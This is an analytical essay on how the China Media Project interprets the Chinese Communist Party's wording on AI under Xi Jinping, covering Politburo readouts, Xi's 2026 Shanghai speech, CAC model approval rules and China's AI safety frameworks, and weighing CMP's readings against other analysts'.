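# How the China Media Project reads the Chinese Communist Party's language on AI under Xi Jinping

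## What is the China Media Project, and how does it read Party texts?

The China Media Project (CMP) is an independent research group that studies Chinese media and the political language of the Chinese Communist Party. In recent years, its writers have studied how Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, and the officials and newspapers under him describe artificial intelligence (AI), and what their wording implies about how they mean to use and control it. The Party publishes a great deal about AI but explains very little about how it reaches its decisions, so outsiders who want to know its intentions spend much of their time studying its phrasing.

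The journalists Qian Gang and Yuen-ying Chan started the China Media Project (CMP) at the University of Hong Kong. Qian had been managing editor of the newspaper Southern Weekly, and Chan directed the university's Journalism and Media Studies Centre. CMP's *About Us* page gives 2004 as the launch year, but David Bandurski, who joined in 2004 and now directs the project, told The Diplomat (2014) that it started in 2003. He recalled that commercial papers such as Southern Metropolis Daily were then reaching enormous audiences with serious reporting, and that nobody was systematically studying how they could do this under strict controls. CMP now works from the United States, with a research hub in Taipei. Alex Colville, a researcher with a background in coding and data journalism, writes much of its work on AI, including tests of Chinese language models.

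CMP also publishes *Lingua Sinica*, a biweekly newsletter on Chinese-language media, and runs an online map of such media worldwide under the same name. Its other reference work is a dictionary of Party terms, which in January 2026 listed more than 120 entries, none with artificial intelligence in the title. So when CMP writes about AI, it mostly applies a vocabulary that the Party developed for newspapers, television and the web.

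### Why the wording matters

Xi seldom speaks about AI at length in public. One of the few places his views come out is the Politburo's collective study session, where an expert lectures the Party's top leaders on one topic and Xi then speaks. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, writes that Party staff choose the expert and shape the lecture to fit the leader's priorities. A professor who lectured in 2013 spent more than three months preparing, and there can be three dress rehearsals. Xi uses these two-hour sessions to make sure that everyone below him knows what he thinks, and does not normally work out new policy in them.

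The public gets a readout, the official summary that the state news agency Xinhua usually issues, but no recording or slides. Officials then build on that text. The industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain, for instance, quoted what Xi had said at a study session in 2019. A phrase in a readout matters in practice because it may later appear in a document that companies have to obey.

Small edits attract attention because Party drafters reuse a great deal of text word for word, so readers assume that any change was deliberate. Analysts therefore compared the readout of the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI with the one from 2018, looking for wording that was new, longer or more prominent.

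Where a text appears matters too. The People's Daily is the Party's flagship newspaper, and its front page shows what the leadership wants people to notice that day. Bandurski points out in *Doctrine of Good Fortune and Disaster* that China's leaders have for generations used visits to the paper to lay down their press policy. Foreign reporters treat its commentaries as close to government statements. In *World does not want AI Iron Curtain, China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, the South China Morning Post presented a June 2026 commentary as one of Beijing's clearest accounts of how AI fits into relations with the United States.

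Qiushi ("Seeking Truth") is the Party's leading theoretical journal. It sets out doctrine at length, sometimes under Xi's own name, and the People's Daily then publicizes it. Tracking People's Daily's *State Council Discusses Functional Zoning Strategy* (2026) noted that on 16 June 2026 the newspaper's front page carried a report on a Xi article in Qiushi, a collection of his remarks on education, science and talent. But not everything Qiushi publishes carries equal weight. Qiushi's *推动人工智能以人为本、向上向善* (2026), a commentary that appeared on the journal's website two days after Xi's speech on AI in Shanghai in July 2026, goes through his four proposals in order and praises them. It is useful for learning which lines officials are supposed to repeat, but it is much weaker evidence of what Xi thinks than an article he has signed.

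CMP counts phrases as well as comparing them. Bandurski (2007) plotted the use of "guidance of public opinion" in more than 300 newspapers over eight months and found a surge as a Party congress approached. Repetition can also make Bandurski suspicious. In October 2025 he discussed eight articles, published over eight days, that all assured readers the economy was thriving. CMP introduced his piece by asking when confidence had come to need so much convincing. Readers cannot tell from a count alone whether heavy repetition means that leaders are sure of a line or that they worry nobody believes it.

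### The Party's vocabulary

*Public opinion guidance* is the policy of steering news and public discussion to keep the regime stable. CMP also calls it "information guidance" when writing about AI. Bandurski's *Guidance of Public Opinion* traces the term to the Party's criticism of Zhao Ziyang, the general secretary who lost his post over the 1989 protests in Beijing. That May, Zhao had told propaganda officials to "open things up just a bit". The Party later said that sympathetic coverage followed and the protests grew. After the killings of 4 June, its leaders concluded that a loosely controlled press had helped cause the crisis. Radio Free Asia's *How the Chinese Communist Party manages public opinion* gives the same origin.

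Bandurski lists seven requirements that usually make up the policy. Several are ordinary censorship, under which media must not publish anything at odds with the Party and must reject news that is not in its interest. Others require media to promote Party policy and to win over the public where it disagrees with the Party. Guidance therefore involves persuading people as well as deleting content, which matters a lot once AI can write the persuasive text. The policy also applies to many people besides journalists. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the body that controls online content and now approves public AI models, required both the providers and the users of chat groups to "adhere to correct guidance".

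Xi hardened the Party's line on journalism soon after he took power. In 2013 the Party circulated an internal directive known as Document 9, which rejected independent, public-interest journalism as "the West's idea of journalism". In it, the Party accused people who promoted that idea of wanting to "gouge an opening through which to infiltrate our ideology". Bandurski quotes the directive in an article for the China Media Project (2026) about a forum on AI and the media. Later in 2013, during a crackdown on popular independent voices on social media, the Party took up the phrase *positive energy*. It means uplifting content, particularly content that shows the Party and government in a good light, which editors could run in place of the journalism Document 9 rejected.

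The Party has a parallel set of terms for foreign audiences. *Discourse power*, literally "the right to speak", is influence over the narratives and norms that other countries accept. In *Discourse Power*, Chen traces the term through old issues of the People's Daily and other state media. A commentator used it in 2000 to describe Western dominance in art, and Xinhua used it in 2003 in writing about carmakers that lacked their own technology. After foreign criticism over Tibet in 2008, officials increasingly blamed China's bad press on a lack of discourse power. In 2021 Xi told a study session that China needed discourse power that "matches our comprehensive national power and international status".

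Researchers outside CMP define discourse power in much the same way. DFRLab's *Chinese discourse power* (2023) describes it as an ability to set the narrative agenda and so reshape global governance and values. The term covers technical rules as well as news. In 2016 Wang Xiujun, then deputy director of the CAC, told a standards committee that "whoever sets standards has discourse power", according to an entry on the term by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. AI involves both, since chatbots answer questions about China and governments are still arguing over the rules for them.

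*External propaganda*, which officials also call international communication, is the Party's messaging to people abroad. Lyhne-Gold writes in *External Propaganda* that the Party has long held that audiences inside and outside China need different treatment. The internet has made the two audiences much harder to keep apart. In August 2013 Xi told propaganda officials to "tell China's story well", and provinces and cities have since opened communication centres to do this.

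*Anquan* (安全) is also hard to translate because it means both "safety" and "security", and an English reader has to guess which from the context. Both senses occur within a few lines of *人工智能向何处去* ("Where Is AI Heading?"), Yuan's (袁, 2026) summary for China News Service of Xi's July 2026 speech. Xi wanted a firm *anquan* baseline against misuse, with AI always under human control, which sounds like what Western researchers call AI safety. He then objected to countries that stretch the idea of national *anquan* and put their own above that of others, which is a geopolitical complaint about security. A translator who uses the same English word throughout will make Xi sound more focused on either AI safety or national security than he does in Chinese.

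### The front page of 17 August 2026

A People's Daily front page shows how CMP uses these tools. On 17 August 2026, the paper ran two columns of almost identical design side by side, just below the masthead. The red title "The General Secretary's Concern and Its Echoes on the Ground" stretched across both. The left column was about AI in China and the right was about AI in the world. Each began with a quotation from Xi.

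The quotation at the top of the left column, People's Daily's *向上向善 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), came from the April 2025 study session. In it Xi called for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and equitable" direction, so the formula was already sixteen months old. In the full text, which China Military Online reprinted, the reporters Yu Sinan and Li Junqiang took the three adjectives one at a time and gave examples of each:

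- Under "beneficial" they described an AI agent that watches for floods in Longgang, a district of Shenzhen. After a rainstorm warning on 18 June it analysed 243,000 images and sent out more than 1,500 alerts.
- Under "safe" they listed rules on recommendation algorithms, digital labels for AI-generated content and plans for a comprehensive AI law.
- Under "equitable" they went to Shache county in Xinjiang, where the remotest village is a four-hour drive from the county hospital. Only about half of the X-rays from its township clinics used to be good enough to use. Since the county began working with the company United Imaging and adopted "AI and other advanced technologies", the figure has passed 90%.

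The coverage is a good example of positive energy. Every case it describes is a success, and the reporters don't say how much of the improvement in Shache came from AI and how much from the rest of the programme.

The right column, *弥合鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠包容发展* (People's Daily, 2026), opened with a line from Xi's July speech, in which he called for international cooperation to help the Global South build its AI capacity, narrow the digital divide and avoid "new historical injustices".

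Bandurski's article for the China Media Project (2026) appeared the next day. He reads the layout as a borrowing from the *duilian*, the traditional Chinese pair of matching lines, and the pairing as a claim to legitimacy both at home and abroad. The layout is visibly symmetrical, but the idea that the editors had couplets in mind is a plausible guess. He also calls the design rare without counting earlier front pages, though CMP has done similar counts elsewhere.

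Other parts of Bandurski's reading are less closely based on the text. He paraphrases the left column as a promise from the leadership to the reader, "You will not be placed in danger", and extends the benefits to "all Chinese", whereas the reporters wrote only that more and more people were enjoying the results. He also attributes the approach in both columns to "Chinese wisdom", in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in the left one. His claim that the page advertises a superior political system has better support, though he describes the superiority as implied. The opening quotation from Xi calls for using the strengths of the "new whole-nation system", meaning state-led mobilisation. Bandurski closes by calling harmony the "most duplicitous of promised goods". That judgement is his own, but the reporters do mention a "harmonious ecosystem" of humans and machines.

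Bandurski's boldest inference is about public opposition to AI, which the left column doesn't mention. He contrasts the page with local protests against AI data centres in the United States, Britain and Germany, and thinks a similar backlash is unlikely in China, where the future of AI is "a promise from on high". He may well be right, but this is a forecast about Chinese politics, and a front page offers little support for it. Editors working under public opinion guidance would have good reason to leave out any such protests in China, so the lack of coverage is poor evidence that residents are content or too frightened to object.

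### Limits of the method

Readouts have the same problem. They don't show what editors cut from Xi's remarks or whether anyone in the room disagreed. A phrase in a readout also doesn't commit anyone to act on it. In July 2024, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Writing after the April 2025 session, the ChinaTalk contributor could find few results beyond a new association that seemed to exist mainly for talking to foreigners, and concluded that the leaders' actions would show whether they were serious.

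Outsiders cannot see the arguments behind a text either, so a method that works from published language will miss them. In his article on the media forum, Bandurski concedes that if Chinese journalists worry about AI, "those conversations are happening privately, and quietly".

CMP has also misjudged a trend in that language. It once charted "guidance of public opinion" in a database of 120 newspapers and reported signs that the term was "gradually retiring". But Xi told the media in February 2016 to "firmly adhere" to it, and it remains routine in Party guidelines. The chart may have been accurate, but CMP mistook a change in how often newspapers used the phrase for a change in what the Party wanted.

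## How do Xi Jinping and the Politburo describe AI?

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, the country's first comprehensive AI policy. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to become a global leader in the field by 2030. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, treats China's 2025 AI policies as a continuation of that plan.

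CMP's fullest account of this official language is *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues that the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded and published in February 2026. The report notes that the 2017 plan lists China's international position as the most important opportunity AI offers, ahead of national security and then social and economic benefits. It also notes that the State Council already expected AI to help with "maintaining social stability". A contributor to China Brief (2025), a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, concludes from the plan's mention of "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" that general-purpose AI was a core research target from the start. One technical phrase is weak evidence for that conclusion, and neither of the Politburo's later readouts on AI mentions general AI.

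The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, with a lecture by Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University. In the readout, published in English in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi called AI an important "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. Most of his other remarks were about the economy. He wanted scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier of research, and companies to exploit China's vast data and large market. He also wanted AI in schools, hospitals, elder care, government decision-making and public security. He discussed risk near the end, in a paragraph mostly about improving people's lives.

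CMP misreads the "lead goose" (头雁) effect that Xi described at that session. Colville and colleagues write that Xi thought AI could give China this effect, "meaning that wherever China leads in AI, other countries would follow". But in DigiChina's translation the goose is AI itself, which Xi calls a strategic technology with a "strong stimulating nature", so the birds behind it are presumably other technologies and industries. Xi does turn to international competition a few lines later, which supports CMP's broader point that he sees AI as a source of national power, but the idea that other countries would follow China is CMP's own.

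### What changed between 2018 and 2025

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025, seven years after the first. According to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), AI is the only science and technology topic to have had two sessions. By then, the United States and its allies had restricted chip exports to China for more than two years, and the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had just released models that impressed the whole industry.

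The English text of the 2025 readout, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Set beside the 2018 readout, it shows these changes:

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance | Core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" | "High-end microchips and foundational software"; an "autonomously controllable" system |
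| Applications | A path "guided by demand and driven by the market"; many uses in public services and policing | "Strongly oriented toward applications", now in the headline; mainly industry and science |
| Risk | "Analysis and prevention of potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Condition for AI | 安全、可靠、可控 | 安全、可靠、可控 |
| Other countries | Competition only | Help for the Global South; shared rules and standards |

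Xi had also asked for self-reliance in 2018, but without naming chips. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society calls the 2025 passage a direct response to the threat from American technology controls. The newsletter Sinocism took it as more bad news for Nvidia, the American chipmaker. CMP read it similarly at the time. Lingua Sinica's short item *Directing AI* described the passage as essentially a call for independence from foreign suppliers, and the priorities as "not-so-new". It also noted that officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong quickly held special meetings to show that they agreed, a ritual known as *biaotai*.

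The new emphasis on chips also means that "controllable" has two senses in the same readout. An "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) system does not depend on foreigners. In the formula "safe, reliable and controllable", the word describes a condition the AI itself must meet.

The ChinaTalk contributor thinks that moving applications to the headline implies more interest in spreading existing technology than in inventing more of it. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, goes further in DigiChina's forum. She argues that China believes it can win the competition with the United States through adoption, without racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Her reading fits the headline, but Xi also asked for breakthroughs in basic theory and national planning of computing power, which a push for AGI would also need. Helen Toner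 of CSET points out that the readout doesn't mention large language models, AGI or even generative AI. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specializes in computer vision. The text is therefore poor evidence for or against a Chinese race to AGI.

The 2025 readout also omits three uses of AI that appeared in the 2018 one: public security, smart cities and "social governance". Neither readout mentions guiding public opinion. Xi dealt with online discussion at a separate session in November 2025, which Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) summarises.

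The passage on risk attracted the most comment. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls it Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, note that safety usually gets a sentence or two in such documents but has a whole paragraph in this one. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, calls the plan for monitoring, early warning and emergency response one of the most specific treatments of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese text so far.

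But Wagner and Zhou also found similar mechanisms in Chinese ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a national emergency plan revised two months before the session. They conclude that Xi amplified existing policy without changing its direction. Xi gave no example of a risk. The ChinaTalk contributor thinks his wording echoes a new Chinese safety association, which had talked of warning thresholds for AI that might threaten human existence. The association may be the source, but a monitoring system could just as well be for fraud, job losses or political unrest.

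The condition placed on AI was worded identically in Chinese in 2018 and 2025, though the English translations could suggest otherwise. DigiChina translated the 2018 phrase as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while CSET has "safety, reliability, and controllability" for 2025. The drafters did tie this condition more closely to development in 2025. The official theme in 2018 was AI's "current status and trends", and in 2025 it was strengthening its "development and supervision". Even so, the 2025 readout has three paragraphs on technology, industry and policy support, and only one on risk.

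Analysts disagree most sharply about Xi's statement that AI can be an "international public good". Singer believes Xi borrowed the idea from a 2024 statement in Venice, where Chinese and foreign scientists discussed AI safety as a global public good. The ChinaTalk contributor accepts that the Venice statement may have influenced Xi but thinks he changed the meaning. The scientists wanted countries to cooperate on reducing dangers, while Xi was offering the benefits of AI to countries that work with China. ChinaTalk's reading is closer to the text, because Xi's sentence comes in a paragraph about helping the Global South build its technology. The contributor's argument from Xi's choice of "international" over "global" is much weaker, since Xinhua's own English report used "global". In July 2025 the government repeated the phrase in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial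 Intelligence* (2025).

### AI+ and the 70 percent target

Premier Li Qiang had launched the AI+ campaign in March 2024, a year before the second study session. He modelled the name on Internet+, a 2015 campaign to bring the internet into industry. Colville and colleagues list the AI investment funds that followed: a national fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), founded in January 2025, and several provincial and city funds.

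In August 2025 the State Council (2025) issued detailed instructions for the campaign, naming six fields for AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Development and security appear together here too, in a list of principles that includes forward planning, "openness and sharing" and "security and controllability".

The State Council's target is for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Colville and colleagues wrongly say it was "demanding that AI be adopted into 70 percent of Chinese society and infrastructure" within two years. A bilingual State Council text refers to "applications such as" these devices and agents, which is slightly broader but still much narrower than society and infrastructure. China could get a long way towards the target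 through sales of phones with AI assistants, even if most of its hospitals and power stations used no AI.

Other writers have also read the figure too broadly. Lin's (2025) *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, applies it to AI applications across all six fields. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* takes it to mean 70 percent of people in China. The State Council invites this confusion by not saying what the 70 percent is a share of. CMP is still right that the campaign is meant to reach almost every part of Chinese life. In the same sentence, the State Council calls for "broad and deep integration" of AI with the six fields, but gives no figure for this.

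### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Vaid (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW, in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, that it was the first time he had attended in person. State media published the full text of the speech as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), so analysts had more than the usual official summary.

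Xi repeated his calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and his offer to help the Global South. He also said governments should keep refining their measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says Xi had used the phrase in January about future technologies in general, but that this is his first known use of it for AI. Xi also separated "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which she thinks could mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves. She adds that he may not share the concerns of the international AI safety community.

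Xi made safety the second of his four main points, after innovation. This struck Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety until last. Xi linked innovation and safety by comparing AI to a "fine steed" that gallops "with both speed and stability".

In Shanghai, Xi told foreign guests that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and said nothing about chips or self-reliance. In April 2025 he had told the Politburo that China must "win superiority in the field of AI". These aims are compatible, since a country can want both the best technology and many partners using it. But anyone who read only the Shanghai speech would miss how competitive Xi is about AI at home. The paired columns on the People's Daily front page a month after the Shanghai speech also kept the two messages separate.

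The speech also settled Xi's position on open source for the time being. In China the term usually covers models whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt, even when the company keeps its data and training code private. In its 2021 five-year plan, the government encouraged developers to share code, and it aims for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. Xi did not mention open source in the 2025 readout, but in Shanghai he called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

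Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains that people had begun to doubt the open-source policy because frontier models cost more and more to train, which tempts companies to charge for them, and because powerful models are riskier to give away. She thinks Xi is staying with open source because it could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. CMP had already called a reversal "unthinkable", based on Xi's promise in November 2025 to expand open-source cooperation. That was too confident, because Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some open models, and a government can praise open source while holding back its best systems.

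### Historical weakness, discourse power and the Global South

In CMP's *Guided Intelligence*, Colville and colleagues argue that Chinese leaders see AI as a remedy for China's historical weakness. In this account, Britain embraced the Industrial Revolution and built an empire, while China turned away from new technology and suffered for it, and the Party is determined not to repeat the mistake.

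The evidence for this comparison between Britain and China is weaker than it appears. The report attributes it to a People's Daily editorial in one place and to the CAC in another, but both endnotes cite the same March 2024 article, which was bylined Xin Ping and posted on the CAC's website. That article was about new technology in general, with AI as one part of it. Xi spoke of seizing a technological revolution at both study sessions, and in Shanghai he described the steam engine as an invention that had moved the whole world forward. But he does not draw the bitter lesson about Britain and China in any of these texts.

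CMP next argues that AI is a route to discourse power. It quotes Gao Wen, the lecturer from 2018, who wrote in the People's Daily that whoever opens up new areas of AI "will command greater discourse power on the international stage". Colville and colleagues appear to date the quote to 2018, but their endnote gives February 2025. The later date arguably helps them, because it shows the idea in the Party's main newspaper two months before the second study session. But Gao is an adviser, and Xi did not use the term "discourse power" in either readout or in Shanghai. For Xi's own view, CMP cites a 2013 speech in which he described a "public opinion struggle" with the West. That speech shows how much he cares about China's voice abroad, but he gave it four years before China had a national AI plan.

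CMP's claims about the Global South are better supported. In October 2023 Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, his proposal for international rules on AI, at a forum of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Colville and colleagues doubt that the venue was only symbolic. They think China offers poorer countries cheap, open models and technical help, and gains influence in return. They cite a 2024 agreement in which African leaders accepted China's approach to AI security alongside promises to build up the continent's AI capacity. By the time CMP wrote, only Chinese companies had presented their products at a United Nations group on AI capacity that China leads with Zambia.

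Xi's promises in Shanghai fit this account well. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, and he celebrated the opening of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in the city. Other analysts mostly agree with CMP. Schaefer sees the organisation as a way to get the Global South to use Chinese technology, and the ChinaTalk contributor had already described the 2025 offer as a way to bind together a sphere of influence.

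CMP also raises a concern about information. The Governance Initiative opposes using AI "to manipulate public opinion, spread false information" or interfere in other countries, and Colville and colleagues respond that in China the Party decides what counts as false. The specialists in DigiChina's 2025 forum barely mention this. They were writing about a readout that does not mention public opinion. CMP was writing for an agency worried about foreign propaganda, and it drew on regulations, academic articles and its own tests of chatbots.

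Loke thinks economic value guides China's AI policy, whereas CMP puts geopolitical advantage first. The 2017 plan gives CMP's view some support, but Xi spent far more of both study sessions on industry and science than on influence abroad, so Loke's order of priorities fits the readouts better.

They also disagree about how seriously to take the language on risk. CMP suspects that much official talk of catastrophic risk is meant to reassure foreigners and help Chinese AI sell abroad. Singer and the ChinaTalk contributor see signs of real concern in the 2025 readout, which CMP's report quotes only for its line on the Global South. CMP's explanation fits that text less well, because Xi was telling Chinese officials what to build. However, Singer later co-wrote the study that CMP cites for its view that advanced AI safety is "a secondary priority to AI development and economic growth". Xi may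 well be worried about AI but consider growth more important.

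## What does the Party mean by safe and controllable AI?

Chinese leaders have wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" since at least 2018, but the Politburo's readouts don't define the words, and *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Analysts therefore look for the meaning in the rules officials write for AI companies. Some rules restrict what a chatbot may say about China, while others deal with AI that helps terrorists or escapes human control.

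In *How China Sees AI Safety*, published by the China Media Project in July 2025, Colville argues that in official Chinese usage, AI safety means first of all the political security of the regime. He was responding to a belief he saw spreading in the West that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had argued that the official term "AI safety" was beginning to cover existential risks. Sheehan's colleague Scott Singer had found a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Colville supports talks on those risks, but thinks that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

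### How a public model gets approved

The approval process for AI services is evidence of what the Party means by "safe and controllable" AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville and colleagues, reports that the measures require AI services to respect "core socialist values", the Party's official list of civic virtues, and prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the image of the state. Training data and answers must also be "accurate" and "reliable", and the Party decides what meets those standards.

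The CAC's first draft was harsher. In an interview with Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan said it was softened because other parts of the bureaucracy, worried about the economy and competition with the United States, objected to sacrificing the AI industry to censorship. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe control and growth as competing aims and say the balance between them depends on how strong China believes its technology and economy are.

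A company must "file" its model with the CAC before offering it to the public. It submits its guidelines for labelling and vetting data, its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that make the model cut an answer short. CAC staff reportedly then run their own tests. Supervision continues after approval. Entrepreneurs at a Shanghai conference in July 2024 told Sheehan about their dealings with the CAC, and he concluded that it was still constantly testing models and changing what it would accept "every day, every week", which was closer supervision than he had expected.

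The detailed requirements are in Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services, a national standard from TC260, a technical committee under the CAC. The standard was officially released on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year, though CMP dates its release to March 2025 in one text and May 2025 in another. CMP's *Guided Intelligence* correctly places the CAC directly under the Party's Central Committee, but Colville's article for CMP places it under the Propaganda Department.

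Under the standard, developers must guard against 31 risks. The first are violations of core socialist values, including "undermining national unity and social stability" and "endangering national security". Colville acknowledges that some of the other risks match international practice. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content the model offers, and update it at least once a month.

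A set of sample questions gives an idea of what such tests look for. CMP found only one about biological weapons, which asks how someone could accuse a country online of making them without firm proof. A model passes if it refuses to help spread this damaging rumour. The question doesn't test whether the model would help someone make a weapon, which is what safety researchers elsewhere worry about. Another question, on promoting democratisation in Taiwan, is listed under separatism.

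CMP slightly overstates what these samples show. In his 2025 article, Colville says that a key body in the drafting process created part of the set, and that someone marketed it as a supplement to the standard. *Guided Intelligence* later says the questions "appear to have been created by the standards committee" and therefore to have the CAC's approval. The earlier, more cautious description makes the samples weaker evidence of what the CAC itself wants. CMP also accepts that companies almost certainly run other, unpublished safety tests. But CMP's account of the standard's order of priorities doesn't depend on the samples and is well supported.

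Colville uses the standard to reinterpret the agreement that had impressed Singer, a safety pledge signed by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024. The companies promised "red-teaming", or asking a model awkward questions to check that its answers are safe. Ten of them also contributed to the standard, whose contents had been in preparation since at least February 2024. Colville infers that they had the CAC's kind of red-teaming in mind. They must at least have known that they would have to do it, though they could also test for other dangers.

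*Guided Intelligence* adds that top Chinese companies "stayed behind" when firms from around the world attended a 2024 summit in Seoul, and signed their own commitments later. This account omits Zhipu, one of China's leading AI start-ups, which signed the international commitments in Seoul (Sheehan, 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*).

### Who was Framework 2.0 for?

In September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding list of nearly thirty risks with suggested safeguards. Colville and colleagues say it was the first Chinese government document to mention the "catastrophic risks" of AI. They note that the framework doesn't define the phrase, and they think the drafters probably included it for foreigners.

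The China Media Project gives two main reasons for its reading. First, an expert commentary that accompanied the framework says the framework aims to "gain international trust in security and compliance" so that Chinese AI can expand abroad. Second, the Chinese version warns that illegal content from AI models could threaten "social stability, public safety, and ideological security", but the English version omits "ideological security".

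The omission suggests that someone thought the phrase would put foreign readers off. It was easy to spot, because the English text was at the back of the same file as the Chinese, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The omission shows that the drafters toned down the politics for foreigners, but not that they added warnings about catastrophe to please them, since Chinese readers got those warnings too. In a Chinese-language explainer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

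Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework was aimed more at domestic readers than foreign ones. They accept that the official English translation and the calls for cooperation suggest a foreign audience. But the CAC launched the framework at its own annual cybersecurity week, when it could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. The first version, from 2024, had also quickly led to work within China, where TC260 took less than four months to draft a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

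The framework's safeguards are fairly specific, and include keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training and fitting AI systems with "circuit breakers" for emergencies. Chinese officials also wanted credit abroad. A commentator quoted in China Daily, a state newspaper for foreign readers, presented the framework as "further aligning with international norms". But Sheehan and Singer have the stronger argument, because a document that Chinese standards bodies use as a work plan is unlikely to be mainly an advertisement.

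They agree with CMP about much else. They write that control of politically sensitive content has been the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules and expect it to remain so. They also find the framework's answer to the dangers of open-source models unsatisfying, because it offers little beyond advice that developers assess inherited flaws more thoroughly.

Open source is central to CMP's case that the government's commitment to safety is limited. Once a company has published a model, it cannot stop criminals from downloading it. Officials have acknowledged this danger but have not changed the policy, which helps Chinese technology spread. This is stronger evidence than anything CMP draws from the wording of the framework, because here the government would have to give up some of that spread to improve safety.

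In December 2025, CMP made a broader case against Chinese leadership on AI in *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* It was responding to an article in the journal *Nature* that urged other governments to "get on board" with the World AI Cooperation Organization, then still a Chinese proposal. The article cited China's dedication to regulating AI as a reason to let it lead. CMP replied that readers should expect "China first, not safety first".

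Colville's reply looks at what happens when rules get in the way of growth. He recalls that provincial governments constantly broke environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. His recent example is Hello Auto, a self-driving car venture that planned to have 70,000 vehicles on the road by 2027. One of its test cars ran over two pedestrians within months of its launch. CMP also found that some Chinese models easily gave out dangerous information. These are good reasons not to judge safety by the number of regulations, as the *Nature* article seems to do. They are weaker evidence of what the leaders believe, since a government can fear something and still regulate it badly.

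### The case that official views have changed

Sheehan thinks that senior leaders who used the formula "safe, reliable and controllable" in earlier years mostly meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, rather than preventing catastrophe. He told Colville that until mid-2023 the Party treated AI regulation as a matter of managing public opinion and left it to the CAC.

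He traces the change to Chinese scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, who had lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018, co-wrote a paper on AI that could improve itself until it far surpassed human intelligence. He and his co-authors warned that without countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The same year, an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used similar words in 2023. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, has joined Western colleagues in warning that AI could lead to human extinction.

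Sheehan sees the Central Committee's call in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety as the best sign that this concern had reached the Party's top leaders. He points to its placement after passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity. The committee dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section, so *anquan* here probably means protection from large accidents or attacks. The follow-up documents were less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, whereas a People's Daily article called for research into "frontier safety technology".

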